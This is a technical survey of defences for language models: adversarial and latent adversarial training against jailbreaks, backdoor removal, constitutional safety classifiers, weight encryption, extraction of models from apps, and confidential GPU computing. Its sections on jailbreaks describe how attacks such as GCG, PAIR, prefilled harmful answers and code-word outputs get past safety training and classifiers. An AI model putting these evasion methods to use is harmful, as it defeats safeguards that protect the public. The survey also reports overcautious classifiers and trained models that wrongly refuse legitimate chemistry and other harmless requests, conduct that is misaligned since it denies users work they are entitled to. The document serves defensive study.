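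Ordinary adversarial training also seemed to stop one type of poison, in which the attacker makes small changes to many training images to lower the model's overall accuracy. The reasoning is simple. Suppose the attacker changes an image x to x + a, where no value in a exceeds the training limit. The training program searches all changes within that limit, and one of them is −a, which restores the original. Therefore

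max over δ in S of L(w, x + a + δ, y) ≥ L(w, x, y)

and a model with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned images must also have a low loss on the clean ones. The argument doesn't cover false labels or large, visible triggers.

Wen and colleagues found a way round it in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023) by altering the training images so that different classes became hard to tell apart in the features that a robust network uses. The inequality still holds, but training can no longer make its left side small, so it puts little constraint on the right side. The poison clearly lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, even when the limit on the attacker's changes was no larger than the one used in training.

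## Added training data for language-model safety

Developers want to protect chatbots from jailbreaks the way adversarial training protects image classifiers. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data can help very little on its own. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open model, on about 1,000 safety examples. The success rate of one automated jailbreak fell only from 92% to 88%.

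### Why the image methods do not carry over

An attacker can alter an image by following the gradient in small steps, since a pixel can become slightly brighter, but altering text means replacing whole tokens with others from a fixed list. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack, uses gradients to estimate which replacements are promising, but then has to run the model on thousands of candidates.

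Adversarial training also needs a set of changes to the input that leave the right answer the same. For photographs, limiting the change in each colour value to 8/255 mostly ensures this. Text has no equivalent limit. "How do I kill this process?" is a question about computers, but changing the last word to "neighbour" makes it a request for help with murder. Translating that second question into French changes every word, but the model should still refuse. Counting changed words would therefore place the harmless question close to the harmful one, and the harmful one far from its own translation.

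### Recovery examples

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on what it has already written. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Before safety training, the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

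When the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued it harmfully about half the time. Anyone running an open model can supply such an opening, and so can users of some commercial services. Ordinary safety training does little to prevent the harmful continuation, because people don't write example answers that start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects the problem either, since a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

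Qi and colleagues wrote such examples artificially. Each combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, written h≤k, and learns to continue with the refusal. Training minimises

α · average[ −log p(r | x, h≤k) ] + (1 − α) · average[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

The second term uses ordinary requests x′ and the original model's answers y′ to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The researchers used 256 harmful examples and set α to 0.2. They set k to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat this way and compared attack success rates before and after.

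| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the randomness of the output, on the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varying the randomness of the output, on a third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

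The model's answers to ordinary requests hardly got worse. A judge preferred them to an older OpenAI model's answers 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

The low success rates for the attack that supplies the start of a harmful answer are not surprising, because the attack closely resembles the training data and its openings were all shorter than the longest ones in training. GCG, which still worked nearly a fifth of the time, usually searches for text that makes the model begin with an agreeable phrase. Recovery examples make such an opening less useful to an attacker, so an attack that targeted text further into the answer might succeed more often.

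Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples had raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues found that the new version was still vulnerable to hostile fine-tuning, though less so in several cases.

Later work has extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly they suppress each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models often detect that an answer is harmful while writing it. Partway through an answer, its method inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal values there. These values distinguish harmful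 answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer.

### Altering the numbers instead of the words

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and numbers can change slightly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore altered the embeddings of a harmful request and left its words alone. They limited each token's change to between 5% and 10% of the typical size of an embedding, depending on the model. Ten gradient steps find the change δ that makes a chosen harmful answer ŷ most likely. Training then lowers

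−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

where y is a refusal. The first term makes the refusal more likely despite the change, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. This is a version of the min-max objective for images, but with an attacker who wants one particular answer. The researchers also trained on ordinary conversations, or penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it could learn to refuse everything.

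The new method takes far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that ran GCG during training. R2D2 needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example, while the new method needed 10 of each. Updating the model on one batch took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the new method.

Training on altered embeddings helped considerably against real jailbreaks, even though no real text corresponds to those embeddings. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording a request, succeeded 10% of the time against a model trained this way and 40% of the time against a similar model trained with R2D2. The same fine-tuning without altered embeddings gave no protection. However, the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and PAIR still often worked on two of the other models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs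 via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the protection carries over to text.

Latent adversarial training alters values deeper inside the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) altered the residual stream, the running set of values that each layer reads and adds to. They did this at four layers spread through the network, and only at the token positions of the request. Values at these layers represent more abstract features than embeddings, so the researchers expected the training to change whatever produces the behaviour, not just the response to particular wordings. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

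| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with altered embeddings and internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times less processor time. The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand.

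Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, and report that it worked better than preference training alone. Altering the model's internal values may set off the planted response even when the training data never contains the trigger, and training can then correct that response.

These results from 2024 come from models that are now old, but researchers are still improving both methods. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples that the model handles worst. In place of the average loss, it uses

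T · log( average of exp(Lᵢ / T) )

plus a small correction, where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, but with T = 1 the formula gives 3.7, and the worst example gets 95% of the weight instead of 25%. Adding this to one of Xhonneux and colleagues' methods cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, and on Zephyr-7B from 22.6% to 12.1%. These tests also used only 40 harmful requests, and all four models had seven or eight billion parameters.

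### Generated data for safety classifiers

A developer can also leave the chatbot as it is and train separate classifiers to screen what goes in and what comes out. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic did this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few real examples exist, so the company generated them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects. Purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, while explaining school chemistry is permitted.
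2. A language model without safety training writes requests on every subject in the list, and answers to them.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts, or put them into the form of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless requests and fine-tune one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs.

The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

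Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. A later version, trained to block questions about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks, some of them of types absent from its training data, from 86% to less than 5%. The bounty participants had not attacked this version, so their failure is little evidence of how well it resists universal jailbreaks.

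The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs much less computation. It replaces the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request, and puts a linear probe in front of it. The probe takes a weighted sum of internal values that the chatbot has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system uses both scores together to decide whether to block the answer.

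| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older system added close to the 23.7% reported in 2025, the newest one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the newest system's improvement is smaller than a comparison with the 0.38% reported in 2025 suggests. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

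The evidence that the newest system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Skilled attackers who design their methods around such classifiers can still find universal jailbreaks, though this takes considerable effort and automated tools.

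### Wrongly refused requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, some of them justified. The prototype would have refused 440,000. But an average over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused. Sharma and colleagues' later classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A chemist would therefore be wrongly refused much more often than the average user. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of jailbreaks.

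Harmless training examples help reduce both wrongful refusals and missed jailbreaks. When Sharma and colleagues left out the data generated from the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers became much less robust. They had set a limit on wrongful refusals, so a classifier that confused harmless requests with harmful ones needed a higher threshold for blocking and missed more jailbreaks.

Training the chatbot itself can also make it refuse harmless requests. One version of WARDEN stopped every attack on Llama-3-8B, but the model's score on 40 simple harmless requests fell to 65%. Another version let 4.5% of attacks succeed and kept the model about as useful as ordinary adversarial training did.

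Standard tests can fail to show that a model refuses too many requests. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers often use chat formatting in safety tests but not in knowledge tests. A model that refuses almost everything in a conversation can then score well on both.

### Requests that the developers did not think of

The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user asked politely. Most harmful requests in its training data were commands, and it had learned to refuse commands. Adding polite versions of those requests would correct this particular mistake, but developers can only add the variations they think of.

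Sharma and colleagues' classifiers generally improved as the number of transformations in the training data increased. But Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could evade them by scattering a request among harmless material, or by having the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the request. The exchange classifier was a response to these attacks. Training on more examples might not have been enough, because an output classifier that doesn't receive the request can't interpret the code words.

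Evading a classifier can also make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, try to avoid listing the variations. They argue that earlier latent training made the model misbehave in much the same way each time, usually by complying directly, whereas real jailbreaks also use role-play, code and other languages. Their method searches for several changes to an early layer that have large but different effects on a later one. It maximises the nuclear norm of the effects, which increases with both their size and their variety. For example,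 two effects of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The model then learns to refuse under all of these changes.

Chen and colleagues report that their method made three models of seven or eight billion parameters more resistant to jailbreaks without causing excessive refusals. The method finds varied misbehaviour without examples of jailbreaks, but it still starts from a list of harmful requests, so someone has to decide which subjects to include.

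## Encrypting model weights in storage and transit

Someone who steals a model's weights has the same freedom as a user of an open-weight model. The thief can run the model without its safety classifiers, train away its refusals and study it with white-box access.

A file of model weights is easy to carry away. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key, so the developer's main problem becomes protecting the key.

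### Envelope encryption

A developer could encrypt a 64 GB weight file with a single key, but replacing that key would mean encrypting the whole file again. Envelope encryption instead uses two layers of keys: data keys encrypt the weights, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The master key stays in a key service, a separate system that controls who may use it.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, add this to Safetensors, a widely used file format for language models. A Safetensors file has a header, which lists the model's tensors (its tables of weights, usually several hundred), followed by the tensors themselves. To save an encrypted model, the program does the following:

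1. It generates a random data key kᵢ for each tensor Wᵢ.
2. It encrypts the tensor with that key. This produces an unreadable tensor cᵢ of the same length and a short authentication tag tᵢ.
3. It encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with the master key m.
4. It writes the wrapped keys and the tags into the header and signs the header.

In symbols, with E for encryption,

(cᵢ, tᵢ) = E(kᵢ, Wᵢ)  and  wrapped keyᵢ = E(m, kᵢ)

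To load the model, the program checks the signature on the header, then requests the master key from the key service, sending the header and some information about the machine. The service checks the machine's information against conditions written in the header, such as which devices may run the model, and releases the master key if they are met. The program then unwraps the data keys and decrypts each tensor when it first needs it.

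The authentication tag reveals tampering. It depends on the key and the encrypted tensor, so changing one bit of the tensor makes the tag wrong, and nobody can compute a new one without the key. Zhu and colleagues use AES-GCM, which needs this check because flipping a bit in the encrypted file would otherwise flip the same bit in the decrypted weights. The 256-bit keys have about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try.

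With two layers, replacing the master key is quick because the developer has to re-encrypt only the data keys. For the 32-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which has 707 tensors, these total about 23 KB. Replacing the master key doesn't help against someone who has already unwrapped and kept the data keys. Unlike CryptoTensors, many cloud key services never release the master key. They unwrap data keys on request, so a compromised program exposes the keys to one model rather than to everything the master key protects.

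### What encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running language models. The table shows loading times in seconds.

| Parameters | Transformers, plain | Transformers, encrypted | vLLM, plain | vLLM, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 2.6 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 11.9 |
| 8 billion | 4.6 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 27.1 |
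| 14 billion | 9.6 | 50.2 | 3.1 | 61.9 |
| 32 billion | 21.2 | 107.7 | 7.6 | 111.9 |

Encrypted models took roughly two to six times as long to load in Transformers as unencrypted ones. For vLLM, Zhu and colleagues give an average slowdown of about eight times, but the slowdowns calculated from their loading times range from 6 to 20 times. This delay occurs only once, when the program starts, and the models then produced text at about the same speed as unencrypted ones. The encryption data added a negligible 178 KB to the largest file.

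Most of the delay comes from the way the prototype handles memory. Loading one tensor of about 300 MB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055. Copying the data and converting it for Python took nearly all the rest. At that decryption speed, the largest model would take about 11 seconds to decrypt, but loading the encrypted model in Transformers took 86 seconds longer than loading the plain file. Better code could probably remove most of the difference.

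A developer can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a tenth of them made saving the file only about 5% slower. This could suit a company that has changed a few parts of a public model and wants to hide only those. Zhu and colleagues measured only the time and memory that partial encryption saves, and did not test whether a thief with the other nine tenths could retrain the missing part.

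### Signed model files

Encryption keeps model weights secret, which is unnecessary when the weights are public. Users of a public model still need to know that their copy is authentic, and a digital signature lets them check this.

A signature on a model file works as it does on training data. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and the job-sorting company checks its download with the matching public key. The check fails if an intruder has swapped in a copy with a backdoor, but it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer signed it.

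Older model files in Python's "pickle" format can run code when someone opens them, so a malicious file swapped in for the original could take over the computer as well as give bad answers. Safetensors files contain only data, which removes that danger, but an attacker can still alter the weights. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who takes a road-sign recogniser out of an app, adds a backdoor and puts it back.

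An authentication tag can't replace a signature, because anyone who has the key can make a valid tag. Any customer who can decrypt a model could alter it and pass it on with valid tags. CryptoTensors signs the header, which contains the tags, so an outsider can't change an encrypted tensor unnoticed. The protection seems to have two gaps. Tensors that the developer leaves unencrypted have no tags, so the signature doesn't cover their contents. And someone who knows a data key can construct a different tensor with the same AES-GCM tag, which isn't feasible with a secure cryptographic hash. Signing a hash of every tensor would close both gaps.

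The user also needs the right public key. A CryptoTensors header contains the location of the key that verifies it, and an attacker could write a new header that points to the attacker's own key. The loading program must therefore accept only keys whose trustworthiness has been established independently of the header, for example because a recognised authority has certified them.

### Weights in memory

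An ordinary processor can only run a model on decrypted weights. CryptoTensors keeps each tensor decrypted in memory after its first use to avoid decrypting it again. Anyone who controls the machine may be able to copy the weights from memory, or obtain the key the same way the loading program does.

Encryption in storage and transit protects model weights against someone who steals a disk, finds an exposed backup or intercepts a download. It does not stop an intruder who has taken over the server that runs the model, or an employee whose account can request the key. The service that manages the keys can limit the damage by recording every request, refusing requests from unfamiliar machines and cutting off an account.

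Customers who run the model on their own computers are harder to control. CryptoTensors lets the developer set conditions for the loading program to check, but customers can modify that program. Conditions that the key service checks are stronger, but only if it receives genuine information about the machine, which usually requires protected hardware. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is trustworthy and do not address its security.

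### Models taken from phone apps

Phones provide the best evidence of what happens when the attacker owns the machine. Many apps include a model so that features such as face recognition or bank card reading can work offline. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 with models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app.

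The researchers recognised encrypted files by their entropy, which measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

H = − Σ p_b · log₂ p_b

Here p_b is the share of bytes with value b. If all values are equally common, as in random data, H is 8. Encrypted models came very close to 8, while most unencrypted ones were between 3.5 and 7.5.

Sun and colleagues then ran some of the apps with encrypted models on their own phones and looked for the decrypted models in memory. They selected 82 models but could get only 29 to run, partly because many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered 18 of the 29, or 62%. App makers often buy the same model from the same supplier, so the recovery of those 18 models affected 347 apps. One app encrypted its models twice, which didn't help because they still had to be in memory in plain form when the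 app used them.

The 62% is not a reliable estimate for all apps, because the researchers chose many of the models for their popularity and couldn't test most of those they selected. They also deliberately used simple tools, so a more skilled attacker might have recovered more.

Stolen models could be worth a lot of money. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its face recognition offline. More than half of the apps with models used them for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a real person, so someone with a copy of the model could practise fooling the check in private. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies about their results. Five replied, and two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

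Later studies suggest that AI models on phones are still poorly protected, although the studies measure different things. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that developers had obfuscated only 10.63% of the models in iPhone apps. Obfuscation scrambles a model's structure or labels to make it harder to understand, but someone may still be able to run the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes one study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It also describes DeMistify, a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%), partly by bypassing licence checks.

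Encryption makes model theft harder. In a small pilot for *THEMIS* (2025), an earlier method of extracting models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. In response, *THEMIS* traced more of what each app does while it runs, so those failures may only reflect the limits of the earlier method.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests and trains another model on the answers. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because every paying customer receives the answers in readable form.

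Research on model extraction mainly aims either to train an imitation that behaves like the original or to work out some of the original's weights from its outputs. Zhu and colleagues count such attacks among the threats to language models and cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024). An imitation is usually less valuable than a stolen weight file because it can differ from the original on any request the copier didn't try, and the copier normally needs a capable model to start from.

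Distillation became an international dispute in 2026. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said in February that they had been targets. Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account might not have stopped them. In April, the White House accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to extract capabilities (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

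On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on what they called "industrial-scale" distillation. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the news site MeriTalk, the agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

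China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. In the state-owned Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called the claims groundless. The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the United States of a double standard.

The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, which developers often use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But the American complaint is mainly about how the companies obtained the answers, especially through false accounts. The technique's wide use doesn't show whether they did so, which is a question of evidence.

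Companies can look for suspicious accounts, limit how many requests each account makes and reveal less in their models' answers. But ordinary customers also send large numbers of requests, and someone copying a model can spread the work over many accounts. An opinion article in Just Security argues that the industry's technical defences have proved insufficient and that the US government should impose sanctions.

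### What the EU's code asks developers to do

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with them. The code's security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks signatories to protect the parameters of unreleased models in several ways:

- keep a register of every device and place that holds a copy
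- control access to those devices and raise an alert if someone copies the parameters to an unmanaged one
- encrypt the parameters in storage and transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip made for storing keys
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off
- use protected hardware "as appropriate" while the model runs
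- restrict physical access to the buildings

CryptoTensors' encryption would meet the 256-bit standard. The code also calls for background checks on staff and reviews of software that can reach decrypted weights, along with measures such as limits on how fast data can leave. These limits are useful because large models take up so much space. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB at two bytes each, so a thief would need 23 days to copy it at one megabyte per second.

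Developers may replace these measures with others that achieve the same aims, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They must also state which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop. The commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. It ends when the developer publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules for these advanced models would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

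The rules behind the code have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, its AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that already existed. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that a model's weights have been stolen.

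## Running models inside protected hardware

Confidential computing is meant to stop whoever controls a server from copying decrypted weights out of its memory. It uses an enclave, a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory, using a key that never leaves the chip. The operating system, an administrator or another customer on the same machine can read only the encrypted version. The processor also disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run.

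Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written software. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers no longer have to write custom programs. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. But the owner must now trust an entire operating system, and a bug anywhere in it could let an attacker in.

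### One confidential request, step by step

Suppose the job-sorting company uses a developer's model on a cloud provider's servers. The developer doesn't want the provider to see the weights, and the company doesn't want either of them to see the applications. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that would satisfy both:

1. The processor starts the enclave and measures it, which means hashing the code that it loads.
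2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the measurement and the public key.
3. The developer's key service checks that genuine hardware signed the attestation and that the measurement matches an approved program.
4. The service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave can read it.
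5. The enclave collects the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them in its own memory.
6. The company's software checks the attestation too, then encrypts a job application with the enclave's public key. The provider passes it on without being able to read it.
7. The enclave decrypts the application, runs the model, and encrypts the score before sending it back.

The attestation and the release of the key normally happen once, when the server starts, so they don't slow down individual requests.

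A common way to take the measurement uses a register r that starts at zero. For each component c that loads, the hardware computes

r ← H(r ‖ H(c))

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so an altered program can't pass itself off as the approved one.

A matching measurement shows which program is running, but the program could still be designed to leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to read the source code and compile it themselves into exactly the same file. The key service must also reject old versions with known flaws. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version, break into it and wait for the key.

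The key service is another weak point. If it runs in the developer's cloud account, an intruder who takes over the administrator's login can change the rule about who receives the key, then decrypt the weights without having to attack an enclave.

### Adding a graphics processor

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips from the main processor. Anyone who controls the machine may be able to read data passing between the chips, so that data has to be encrypted.

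The GPU must first show that it is genuine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each of the company's current data-centre GPUs has a private signing key fused into it during manufacture. The enclave receives the key to the weights only after a verification service checks the GPU's signed report and the main processor's measurements.

A GPU normally reads data directly from the machine's main memory, but it can't read the enclave's encrypted memory. The main processor therefore encrypts the data again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts it in an unprotected staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. Results come back the same way.

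A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which constantly exchange partial results. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic, while the previous generation, Hopper, sends it unencrypted. They also say that data in the GPU's own memory is not encrypted, because that memory is in the same package as the processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, agree that Hopper does not encrypt its memory but say that Blackwell does.

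### How much speed a model loses

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares models with and without protection on the H100, a Hopper chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests the same kind of chip with a steady stream of requests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) uses the newer B200. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second the protected models produced. An arrow shows how this reduction changed as the batch size, the number of requests handled together, grew.

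| Model and parameters | Chip | Load | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | H100 | 1 request at a time | 6.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | H100 | 1 request at a time | 4.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | H100 | 1 request at a time | none | Zhu and colleagues |
| Mistral, 7 billion | H100 | 10 requests a second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
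| Qwen3, 30 billion | H100 | 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | B200 | 16 → 64 together | 34.4% → 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | B200 | 16 → 64 together | 2.8% → 1.7% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | eight B200s | 8 → 64 together | none → 5.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 | 4 → 128 together | 2.0% → 7.5% | NVIDIA |

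Large models often lose proportionally less because much of the cost is a fixed amount of time per step. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed once the data is inside it, and the delay comes from sending commands and small pieces of data across the encrypted link. If a step normally takes time t and protection adds c, the share of throughput lost is

c / (t + c)

On the H100, the 8-billion-parameter model took 7.6 milliseconds per token without protection, and protection added about 0.6 milliseconds. The 14-billion-parameter model took 14.3 milliseconds, and protection added about 0.7. The 70-billion-parameter model took about 400 milliseconds, so an extra 0.6 would slow it by only 0.15%, too little to measure. That model was unusually slow because the researchers had compressed it to fit on one chip, so the percentage slowdown looks smaller than it would in a faster setup. On the H200,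 a related chip, protection slowed the same model by 2.3%.

A larger batch can reduce the loss for the same reason, since each step takes longer and produces a token for every request. The smallest model's loss fell to 3.2% when Zhu and colleagues ran as many requests together as the H100 could handle. Chrapek and colleagues saw the loss for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fall from about 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew.

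The number of parameters can be misleading, though. In Wang and colleagues' test, the 30-billion-parameter model lost more performance than the 7-billion one. They don't identify the cause, but the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it may have had less computation to mask the delay.

### Why software makes such a difference

On the B200, every command from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection. A 9-billion-parameter model running on standard software needed about 185 commands per step, which added

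185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that normally took 4.5. Throughput fell by a third. The remedy is to record the sequence of commands once on the GPU and replay it with a single command. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The 8-billion-parameter model in the table had a different problem. After each step, the main processor needs a copy of the new token. Normally it can prepare the next step during the copying, but in confidential mode the whole scheduling program had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, and a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU then lost less than 1% when handling up to 32 requests at once.

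Better software can't remove the performance loss from encrypting traffic between GPUs. This traffic grows with the batch, which is why the 229-billion-parameter model lost more performance as it handled more requests. Spreading that model over four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss, from about 3% to 1.5%, and kept 94% of the throughput. The loss was larger for short answers (14.4% at 256 tokens) than for long ones (1.1% at 2,048 tokens), because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt.

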